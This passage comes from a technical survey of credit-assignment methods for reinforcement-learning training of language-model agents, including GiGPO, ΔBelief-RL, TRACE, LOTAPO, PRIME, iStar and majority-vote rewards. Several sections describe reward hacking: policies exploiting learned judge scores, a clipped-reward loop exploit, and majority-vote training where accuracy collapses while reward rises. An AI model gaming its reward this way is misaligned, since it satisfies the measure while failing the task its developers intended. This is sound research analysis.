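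VinePPO reached higher test accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, with models of both 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. It also has no value network, which saves 112 GB of memory with the large model.

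These savings may not carry over to agents. A 64-turn attempt with nine continuations per turn needs 576 continuations. If each runs for as many turns as the original attempt had left, together they take about as many turns as 290 complete attempts. A trainer could estimate values at fewer points, but the credit would be coarser.

The training program also has to restore the agent's environment, as well as its text, before each continuation. Zhang proves that if something missing from the text affects the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or hurt.

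### Step credit from repeated states

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps using the attempts GRPO already samples. Several attempts at a task often pass through the same state, such as one page of an online shop. GiGPO collects all the actions taken from that state and compares what followed each one.

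If the only reward R comes at the end, an action's return is γⁿR, where n is the number of turns left after it and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting the average return of all actions taken from the same state gives the step advantage, Aˢ. GiGPO adds this to the trajectory's ordinary GRPO advantage, Aᴱ:

A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ

The weight ω was 1 in the experiments. Both advantages can also be divided by a standard deviation, as in GRPO.

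Here is an example based on one in the paper, with γ = 0.9 and no division:

- Rollout 1 starts on a page of search results and opens item 2, which is the wrong product. It goes back to the results, opens item 1 and buys it. Reward 1.
- Rollout 2 starts on the same page, clicks "Next page" and never finds the product. Reward 0.

The agents act from the results page three times in total. Opening item 2 has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 because three more turns follow it. Opening item 1 has a return of 0.9, and clicking "Next page" has a return of 0. The average of the three returns is 0.543.

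| Action | Return | Aᴱ | Aˢ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open item 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.357 | +0.857 |
| Open item 2 | 0.729 | +0.5 | +0.186 | +0.686 |
| Go back to the results | 0.81 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Buy item 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Click "Next page" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.543 | −1.043 |

GRPO without the division would give +0.5 to every action in rollout 1. GiGPO ranks the three choices on the results page correctly, but it still encourages opening the wrong item, and more strongly than it encourages the purchase, because the agent recovered from the mistake. A third rollout that opened item 1 immediately and bought it would lower the wrong click's step advantage to about +0.10.

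The discount is also essential here because with γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, items 1 and 2 would get the same score.

Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop, with eight attempts per task. The table shows success rates for GiGPO without the division, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
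| 1.5 billion | GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| 7 billion | GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The gains of 9 to 13 points are larger than the spread of about 2 to 5 points between runs. Success fell clearly when the researchers removed either of the two advantages. GiGPO needs no extra attempts or extra model, and its calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of about six minutes.

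GiGPO needs states to repeat. If none do, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO is the same as GRPO. In ALFWorld over 65% of states repeated, partly because the untrained agent often went round in circles and partly because the simulator has a limited number of places and objects. States may repeat less often for a search agent, because it writes its own queries and two slightly different queries can return different pages. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are merely similar, but they did not test this.

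Matching pages also doesn't account for what the agent has learned between visits. When the agent returned to the results page in rollout 1, it had already seen that item 2 was wrong, so its second choice was easier than its first.

### Tasks without a reliable check

VinePPO and GiGPO both depend on a trustworthy outcome reward, which many tasks lack. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a weekly report with a completion rate of 92%, although the source data give 78%. A program that checks only whether the file exists would accept the report, and a language model judging its overall quality might too.

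*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a reference answer, but that this worked less well for long or open-ended writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The rubric-based judges of 2026 extend outcome training to more of these tasks, but the policy can exploit their learned scores.

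### Tasks the agent almost never completes

If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from even a perfect check. The advantages in both GRPO and GiGPO are then all zero. With VinePPO, the agent can learn something only if one of the extra continuations succeeds. DeepSeek had a related problem in its early experiments, where models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME problems. It saw substantial gains only after switching to models of 32 billion parameters or more.

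Some of these failures provide little information about the agent. The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or unsuitable tests.

Training on outcomes can also help agents solve new tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how many tasks an agent solves at least once in K attempts. In its experiments, the untrained model did not catch up with agents trained with GRPO, GiGPO or PPO as K grew. It should have caught up if training only made agents more consistent on tasks they could already solve.

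Still, an agent trained only on its own attempts can miss kinds of success it never samples. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses step rewards to look for them. It trains a version of the agent on a learned step-level reward for a while and lets it collect attempts. It then replaces the step rewards with outcome rewards and adds the most successful attempts to the main agent's training data, where they make up an eighth of each batch. This raised average success on ALFWorld and WebShop by about 4.9 points over GRPO and 3.6 points over GiGPO. The main agent still learns from outcome rewards, but finding some of the successful attempts it learns from required a learned step reward.

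## The case for dense signals from the model's own outputs

Some researchers think a language model already contains a usable estimate of its own progress, so nobody has to label steps or train a separate scorer.

As in TreeHCA, the trainer can get the estimate from the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after each turn. Each estimate takes one forward pass and generates no text, whereas each value in the earlier table took eight complete continuations.

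Such a signal can exist even when every attempt fails. If all four answers to the Utzon question were wrong, GRPO would have nothing to learn from. But an attempt that found Danish survey heights would still make the right answer more probable than one that wrongly turned to Spain.

These signals are outcome-anchored, unlike rewards for confidence or for agreeing with a majority vote.

### Rewarding a change in belief

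Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, call their method ΔBelief-RL. Let bₜ be the probability that the agent gives to the correct answer after turn t. The reward for the turn is

ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁ = log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁)

The logarithm makes the reward depend only on the ratio of the two beliefs, which suits a search among many candidates. If a question rules out three quarters of 100 equally likely words, the belief in the right one rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If it rules out three quarters of eight words, the belief rises from 0.125 to 0.5. The reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in both cases.

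Here are the rewards for an agent whose belief starts at 0.01 and then moves to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.20. The last column replaces negative rewards with zero, as ΔBelief-RL does in training.

| After turn | Belief | ΔBelief | Clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | | |
| 1 | 0.04 | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| Total | | +3.00 | 3.69 |

The unclipped rewards telescope to log 0.20 − log 0.01 = log 20 ≈ 3.00, regardless of the beliefs in between. This is potential-based shaping with log b as the potential, except that the final potential is not zero, so the agent gets extra reward for finishing with a high belief in the correct answer. This changes the goal slightly, but in a way most designers would accept.

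Auzina and colleagues first tested whether the beliefs are informative. They recorded the beliefs of two small Qwen3 models while the models read games of Twenty Questions played by DeepSeek-V3.2. Belief in the secret word rose on average, and within a few turns it had risen much more in the games that DeepSeek-V3.2 went on to win. In a second test, the agent proposed eight questions per turn, and a program chose the one whose answer raised the belief most. This clearly increased success rates for all three models. The program has to know the secret word, so the method can't be used in a real game, but the result suggests that a rise in belief is a sign of a useful question.

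### Training on Twenty Questions

In the training game, the agent has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word, and a larger Qwen3 model plays the user who answers them. The agent never sees a list of possible words. It first learned to imitate about 9,000 turns of play generated by a Gemini model, then practised on 1,000 words with 16 attempts at each. The test used 433 other words.

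In training, the reward for a turn has three parts:

rₜ = outcome + λ · max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) + penalties

Every turn receives the outcome of the whole game. The penalties cover badly formed questions, repeated questions and the number of turns, and λ sets the weight of the belief reward. GRPO then compares turns at the same position across games, such as the third turn of each. A turn earns nothing for belief changes in later turns, so a question that only helps set up a decisive one gets credit only through the outcome.

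| Model size | Imitation only | Trajectory-level GRPO | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

The paper's appendix gives 35.7% for the last figure, so the larger model gained 9 to 11 points. Part of this gain is greater consistency, since the share of words that the model guessed at least once in eight games rose less, from 59.1% to 64.0%. Both trained models also beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which is over a hundred times larger and guessed 14.4% of the words. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had not been trained on the game, and the 4-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO beat it too.

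Without further training, the same agents did better than the GRPO agents on four other tasks. With the larger model, they led by 12.6 points at guessing a city, 28.5 points at solving a murder mystery with five suspects, and 11.1 points at diagnosing a customer's problem. The fourth task was drawing out a user's preferences before answering a request. When Auzina and colleagues raised the question limit in Twenty Questions from 20 to 50, the lead grew to 26 points.

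Some transcripts show the two agents using different methods. To find the Indian city of Ujjain, the GRPO agent asked about one state after another and needed 16 questions. The ΔBelief-RL agent asked whether the city was a religious centre, worked through famous pilgrimage sites, and needed nine. In another example, the agents had to find out why a car was vibrating, and the cause was a worn engine mount. The GRPO agent spent many of its questions on the make and model and never found the fault, while the ΔBelief-RL agent found it with its tenth question.

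One result fits the theory less well. In the 4-billion-parameter model, belief in the right word grew faster after ΔBelief-RL than after GRPO. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it grew no faster after ΔBelief-RL than before training, even though success had more than doubled. The smaller model evidently learned something useful from the reward, but its recorded beliefs don't show what it learned.

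### What clipping does to the sum

The clipped column in the table adds up to 3.69 instead of 3.00 because clipping removed the 0.69 penalty for the drop in turn 2. Suppose the agent now goes from 0.20 down to 0.10 and back up to 0.20. The unclipped rewards cancel, but the clipped rewards add another log 2 ≈ 0.69 each time the agent repeats this loop. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles for the same reason, since it was rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalized for moving away.

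This follows from the formula, but Auzina and colleagues do not report an agent that exploited it. Their agents' games became shorter and less repetitive during training, and did so faster than under GRPO. The other parts of the reward also discourage the exploit. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.05 and the best value of λ was 0.1, so a two-turn detour gains more raw reward than it loses only if it lowers the belief by a factor of more than e, about 2.7. A repeated question carries a further penalty of 1.00.

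Auzina and colleagues clip ΔBelief because the unclipped version trained noticeably worse. ΔBelief ranged from about −22 to +24 in their experiments, and the large negative values could outweigh the outcome reward. Squashing the values into a fixed range also did worse than clipping, because it removed useful differences. Their best reward is clipped, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover it.

The weight of the belief reward, λ, matters just as much. Training worked with λ at 0.05 or 0.1 and collapsed at 0.5. Winning a game gives a reward of 2.00, so with λ at 0.5, a rise of 4 in log belief (a factor of about 55 in belief) gives as much reward as winning. Normalising rewards within a group can give even a small dense reward too much influence.

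### TRACE: a scorer that never changes

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take their probabilities from a frozen copy of the policy, made before training starts. After each tool call, the frozen copy reads the transcript so far and gives the reference answer an average log probability per token, ℓ. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, where the small constant keeps the gap above zero. The credit for the next turn is

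δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A turn that halves the gap gets a reward of log 2, and one that leaves it unchanged gets zero. If the answer in the table above were a single token, the rewards for the three turns would be about +0.35, −0.19 and +0.85.

These credits telescope like the unclipped ΔBelief, but they measure something slightly different. Tao and colleagues compare two turns from real transcripts, one that raised ℓ from −5.12 to −1.57 and another that raised it from −10.66 to −7.11. ΔBelief would reward both turns almost equally, since each gained about 3.55. TRACE gives the first 1.18 and the second 0.41, because the second still left the right answer very improbable.

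A search often returns only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two turns. Turns near the end of the attempt also receive a share of the outcome advantage. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that neither addition telescopes exactly. When they switched off the turn-by-turn credit, accuracy was no better than with GRPO, and with the longest look-ahead it was slightly worse.

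The agents trained on synthetic questions that require at least two documents to answer, and they could make up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Only about 3 billion of the larger model's 30 billion parameters are active at a time.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
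| 4 billion | 7.2% | 30.0% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| 30 billion | 8.4% | 36.4% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from outcome rewards alone, and TRACE adds about six points. GSPO, a GRPO variant that also uses only outcome rewards, reached 39.7% with the larger model, which halves TRACE's lead. TRACE also beat all these baselines on three benchmarks with live web search, one of them in Chinese, although the agents had never trained on the live web. Each ablation was run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

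GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, although it clearly beat GRPO in ALFWorld and WebShop, perhaps because a search agent seldom reaches the same state twice. TRACE doesn't need repeated states because it compares each state with the previous one in the same attempt.

Two transcripts show how individual steps receive credit. One question asked for the earlier name of the company behind a database. The agent's first search helped a little, and the next four calls achieved almost nothing. Its sixth call, a reworded search, found the name "Errplane" and received a credit of +5.44. In a failed attempt, the agent already had enough evidence for the right answer when it searched an incomplete page for the surname "Bush". It found no match and concluded that nobody in the group had that name. That search received −4.05.

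### LOTAPO: removing one turn at a time

Useful evidence can at first lower the probability of the right answer. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*. One search returned a passage about Sam-I-Am, the correct answer, who keeps pressing another character to try the dish. The correct answer then became less likely, perhaps because the passage mentions two characters, so comparing the states before and after the search gives the search a score of −1.86. The agent worked out which of the two was the main character only in a later turn.

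After all the searches are finished, LOTAPO replaces one search and its results with a placeholder, leaves everything else in place, and measures how much the average log probability of the correct answer falls. For Sam-I-Am, it fell by 1.56, so the search gets positive credit. The trainer repeats this for every search in the attempt and can score all the versions in one batch, which made a training step only about 4% slower than with outcome rewards alone.

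Normalising the scores within each group can then flip their signs. A harmful search may get a positive score because the others in its group were worse. LOTAPO sets the step credit to zero wherever the normalised and original scores have opposite signs.

Zhu and colleagues compared LOTAPO with IGPO, a method that rewards the change in the correct answer's log probability from one turn to the next. They used each method to train the same 3-billion-parameter model, which could search at most three times per question. The results are averages over seven question-answering datasets.

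| Credit for a search | Without the sign check | With the sign check |
|---|---|---|
| Change since the previous turn (IGPO) | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| Effect of removing the turn (LOTAPO) | 28.5% | 32.6% |

Outcome rewards alone reached 26.3%. Each of the two ideas added only about one point by itself, and most of the gain came from combining them. Zhu and colleagues call the two complementary, but their experiment does not show why the combined gain is so much larger than the sum of the separate gains.

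Scoring turns by removing them can also misassign credit when turns interact. Suppose two searches both return the page with the Danish survey heights, and either search alone would raise the belief in Møllehøj from 0.05 to 0.80. Removing either search changes nothing because the other still supplies the page, so both get zero. A turn-by-turn comparison would give the first search log 16 ≈ 2.77 and the second zero, which is closer to what happened. If the two searches instead return facts that are useful only together, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so both get full credit for it. Zhu and colleagues note that their method does not model such interactions.

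### When the policy scores itself

ΔBelief-RL and LOTAPO take their probabilities from the policy being trained. The same transcript can therefore receive different rewards at different points in training, so these methods are further from the fixed potential that Ng and colleagues assumed. TRACE's frozen copy always gives a transcript the same score.

A policy may also memorize the training answers. If it gives "Møllehøj" a probability of 0.9 after reading only the question, searches can raise log belief by at most log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 in total. The dense signal would then weaken on the tasks the policy has seen most often.

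Progress also becomes harder to interpret. Under LOTAPO, the share of searches with positive credit rose steadily during training. The agent may have been searching better, or the way the scorer assigns credit may have changed. Zhu and colleagues say the trend is consistent with better searching but does not prove it.

However, when a scorer is trained along with the policy, its scores reflect what the policy has learned. Auzina and colleagues point out that one agent may learn something useful from a question while another learns nothing new. A frozen scorer would keep rewarding an agent for looking up the architect of the Sydney Opera House even after the agent had learned his name.

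Tao and colleagues' one test suggests that the choice of scorer may matter less than having one. The small agent reached 35.6% on BrowseComp-Plus with the original model as the scorer, 36.1% with a checkpoint from step 200 of training, and 30.0% with no scorer. Zhu and colleagues describe a compromise called TIPS, whose scorer is a frozen copy that the trainer replaces from time to time.

### Step rewards inside an outcome-trained model

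A second family of methods starts from an outcome reward model, which learns only whether whole attempts are right or wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that such a model can yield step scores if developers write its reward in a particular form. They take two copies of a language model. One, π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π, learns from attempts with outcome labels, and the reward for a complete attempt y is

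r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a positive constant. Training raises r(y) for correct attempts and lowers it for wrong ones, which means that π comes to find correct attempts more probable than π_ref does.

A language model gives a text the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

r(y) = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

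Each term belongs to one step, so it can serve as that step's reward. With β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a step that is three times as probable under π as under π_ref gets a reward of 0.05 × log 3 ≈ 0.055, and a step that is equally probable under both gets zero. Yuan and colleagues call this an implicit process reward model because it is trained without step labels.

The terms up to step t add up to qₜ, and this sum has a meaning of its own. Imagine that π_ref finishes the attempt from step t in every possible way, and average π(y)/π_ref(y) over the results. Each finished attempt counts in proportion to its probability under π_ref, which cancels the π_ref in the denominator for the part after step t. What remains there is the sum of π's probabilities for all possible endings, and that is 1. Only the ratio for the first t steps is left, so

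qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where E is the average over endings written by π_ref. In other words, the running total is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways in which the attempt might continue. The reward for a step is the change in this average, much like the last column of the Utzon table.

The score differs from the ordinary average by an amount that depends on β. If half of the endings have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05. As β shrinks, the score moves from the mean towards the reward of the best possible ending. Yuan and colleagues see a score between these two values as an advantage, since labels from sampled continuations tend to err towards one extreme or the other.

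The derivation uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so the formula holds for any π, even one that has learned nothing. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own outcome score, but their accuracy depends on how well π has learned to tell right attempts from wrong ones.

In the main test, reward models chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to problems from MATH, the competition set that Lightman and colleagues used. The best implicit model picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average. A PRM trained on the same problems and solutions, with step labels from sampled continuations, did so 47.8% of the time. Further training on such labels did not improve the implicit model, though Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that a better way of using them might have helped.

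The copy of the model used for scoring should not also be used as the agent, because reward training can make it worse at solving problems. The underlying model solved 45.2% of 500 MATH problems before reward training, while the copy that became the best scorer solved only 25.8%.

### PRIME: updating the scorer during training

As a policy trains, its outputs drift away from the examples its reward model learned from. Continually retraining the reward model would address this, but collecting new step labels for every batch would be far too expensive. An implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, which the verifier already produces. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, which builds on this observation.

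The policy and the implicit PRM start as copies of the same model. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the verifier checks the final answers.
2. The program drops problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains.
3. The implicit PRM gives every token of the remaining solutions a reward, using the log ratio above.
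4. The same solutions and their outcome labels train the implicit PRM.
5. The program works out the returns from the token rewards and from the outcome separately, adds them together, and updates the policy.

PRIME improved results on challenging mathematics problems by 6.9% over reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, and needed 2.5 times fewer samples to reach the same performance. Cui and colleagues report that updating the process reward model during training was essential.

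The second step limits PRIME on very hard tasks, because neither the policy nor the PRM learns anything from a group in which every rollout fails. TRACE, by contrast, still gives credit to individual turns when the outcome advantage is zero.

### iStar: from tokens to turns

For an agent, a reward on every token is probably too fine. Each turn contains a stretch of reasoning and one action, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, argue that token-level rewards become noisier and less stable as attempts get longer. Their method, iStar, gives each turn a single reward:

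r(aₜ) = β log [π_PRM(aₜ | history) / π_old(aₜ | history)]

Here aₜ is everything the agent wrote in the turn. The pages or game states the environment returns are part of the history, so the agent gets no direct reward for their probability. π_old is the latest snapshot of the policy, whereas Yuan and colleagues' experiments used a fixed reference. The reward is positive if the PRM, trained on recent successes and failures, assigns the turn a higher probability than the policy did when generating it.

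The PRM learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better and one worse. Training it with the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss widens the gap between the two attempts' total log ratios. The program then standardises the turn rewards across all turns in the group, multiplies them by a weight and adds them to the outcome advantage. The formula is the same as GiGPO's, except that the step advantage comes from the PRM instead of repeated states.

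Liu and colleagues tested iStar with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 77.4% of tasks with RLOO alone and on 86.5% with iStar added. PRIME reached 81.5%, which supports the case for scoring turns instead of tokens. GiGPO reached 84.1%, with a spread of 3.9 points between runs, so iStar's 2.4-point lead over it could be noise.

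Implicit rewards weaken the claim that a separate scorer is unnecessary, because the trainer has to hold a second language model in memory and keep updating it, even though no one has to label steps. Like other PRMs that learn from outcomes, this model also inherits the faults of the outcome check.

### The model as its own teacher

DeepSeek-V4's teachers were separate specialist models. A teacher can also be a copy of the same model that is given more information. For example, the agent has only the question and the pages it has found, while the copy also has the reference answer. If the copy assigns one of the agent's actions a much higher probability than the agent did, the action was probably a good one.

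This is closely related to belief change. Write s for the state, a for the action and y for the correct answer. For any consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule says that

p(a | s, y) / p(a | s) = p(y | s, a) / p(y | s)

The left side compares the probabilities that the informed copy and the agent give to the action. The right side is the factor by which choosing that action changes the belief in the correct answer. If the agent would ask for survey heights with probability 0.1 and the informed copy with probability 0.3, the query gets a credit of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The right side uses the belief before the search engine replies, so the credit does not depend on which pages come back. ΔBelief and TRACE instead reward the query and its results together.

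Real language models are not consistent in this way, so the two sides will differ in practice. Knowing the answer can also make the copy a misleading teacher. It might search for "Møllehøj height" straight away, which confirms the answer but makes no sense for an agent that has never heard of the hill, so an agent that imitated it would learn to guess.

AgentOPSD, from November 2026, builds on this kind of teacher by using a better-informed copy of the model to revise the belief. Zhu and colleagues describe a related method, OPID, in which the extra information is skills extracted from complete attempts. The trainer compares what the model would do with and without these skills.

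Self-Credit, from October 2026, instead has the model look back over an attempt and cite the critical turns. For rollout 1 of the Utzon task, a good reply would name the search that established Denmark and the one that found the survey heights, and leave out the old travel page. Such a citation is easier for people to read and check than a change in log probability, but it relies more heavily on the model's judgement. ΔBelief only requires the model to find the right answer more probable when the evidence supports it, whereas citing the critical turns requires it to work out why an attempt succeeded or failed. LOTAPO's procedure could be used to check the citations, since removing a truly critical turn should usually make the correct answer less probable.

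### Tasks with more than one right answer

Belief-change rewards measure an agent's progress against one reference answer. That works well for answers like "Møllehøj" or the name of a city, but Tao and colleagues doubt that it will work for a coding agent, whose correct output may be a patch to several files. Most bugs have more than one good fix. If an agent starts on a different fix from the reference, every sensible edit makes the reference patch less probable, so the agent would get negative credit for good work. Auzina and colleagues expect that training towards a single reference could also make an agent's answers less varied.

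Implicit rewards work better here because they need only a judgement of which attempt was better. Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation with another agent and no reference answer exists. Instead of a verifier, they used a model to score how far the agent reached its goal. iStar raised these scores by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the judge in the evaluation, so these gains are only as reliable as its judgement.

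The agent experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The agents had between 1.7 and 30 billion parameters, and almost all searched for short answers, shopped in a simulated store or played games. LOTAPO's agents made at most three searches, and only TRACE allowed as many as 60 tool calls. The studies evaluate their signals mainly by how often the trained agent succeeds, which doesn't show how well each signal ranks individual actions.

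## Training with no correct answer at all

ΔBelief-RL and TRACE reward an agent for making the correct answer more probable, so they can't be used on tasks where nobody knows the answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to grow as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on outcomes that can be checked.) Answer-free signals avoid this problem by taking the reward from the model's own outputs. If these signals kept working, developers could train on any question they could write down.

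### Votes, entropy and self-certainty

The best-known answer-free signal is the majority vote, which a method called TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) uses. The model makes N attempts at a question, and the most common final answer stands in for the correct one:

rᵢ = 1 if attempt i gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Other signals reward confidence. If pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, and the attempt has T tokens, the token-entropy reward is

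r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy, H, is high when many tokens are about equally likely, so the minus sign rewards confident predictions. Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution U, which gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability:

r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U‖pₜ), where KL(U‖p) = (1/V) Σᵥ log[(1/V) / p(v)]

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, entropy falls to 0.33 and self-certainty rises to 0.51. Neither measure depends on whether the more likely token is correct.

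The same is true of the vote. Suppose the search agent makes eight attempts at the Utzon question, and most of them believe the old travel page:

| Answer | Attempts | Reward from the vote | GRPO advantage from the vote | GRPO advantage from a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelbjerget | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Møllehøj (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Yding Skovhøj | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

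The vote discourages the two correct attempts and encourages the five that answered "Himmelbjerget", the reverse of what the verifier would do.

Sampling more attempts does not correct a majority vote when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors from errors caused by sampling too few attempts. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a vote of nine attempts picks the wrong answer 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 attempts does so about 98% of the time. Some developers filter out questions with close votes, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes, but this doesn't remove questions where a large majority is wrong, because they can't be told apart from questions where a large majority is right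 without outside information.

### Why these rewards sharpen existing preferences

Trainers often maximise the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that objective has a known form. It multiplies the probability of every attempt with a reward of 1 by e^(1/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

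p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

so the odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β). Take β = 1 and start from the vote above, with Himmelbjerget at 0.625 and Møllehøj at 0.25. After one full round of training Himmelbjerget is at 0.82, after two at 0.92 and after three at 0.97. Møllehøj falls to 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02.

Real training takes only one gradient step before the next vote, so each update moves the model only part of the way. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer still approaches 1, as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to entropy, self-certainty and other confidence rewards, and call the effect sharpening. If five of the eight attempts had found Møllehøj, sharpening would have raised the agent's accuracy on this question from 62.5% to nearly 100%.

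In another experiment, a small model was trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. For 22 of the problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it.

### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote rewards matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then accuracy on school competition problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts, but nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

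They compared five signals on this model, tuning each one separately:

| Signal | What it rewards | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Distance from a uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Token entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
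| Probability | High product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. A product of token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so ten tokens at a probability of 0.99 score 0.90 while a hundred score 0.37. An average doesn't penalize length in this way, but repetitive text is easy to predict, so each further repetition raises the average.

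Training on majority votes can also make accuracy collapse. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tracked how many different answers their models gave during training. During the collapse, the models converged on one answer for every problem in a batch, and then on the same answer from batch to batch. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could win every vote by answering "0" to all mathematics problems.

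He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was almost always wrong still improved its results on other competition problems. The researchers think a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, and the policy moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. Another possible reason is that, under GRPO's formula, every advantage is zero once all attempts at a problem agree, so a small set soon stops producing updates.

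This makes answer-free rewards most attractive for test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer. Training with majority voting on the 40 problems of one school competition improved accuracy and did not collapse. But Ye and colleagues present their method as a way to prevent collapse in test-time training too, so a small test set may not always be safe.

### Why wrong votes can still help

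Sharpening doesn't explain how training on wrong majorities could improve results on other problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on the whole batch. All problems share the same model weights, and each update sums contributions from hundreds of problems. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong labels.

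Updates computed from correct answers share a direction, so once the batch is large enough, their sum grows in proportion to B, the number of problems in the batch. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only in proportion to √B. Making the batch four times as large then quadruples the useful part of the update but only doubles the error. If the errors share a direction, both parts grow at the same rate, and a larger batch doesn't help.

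Wilson and colleagues measured these directions on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for the noise from sampling problems, they found that the majority-vote and correct-answer updates pointed the same way in all five, within measurement error. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

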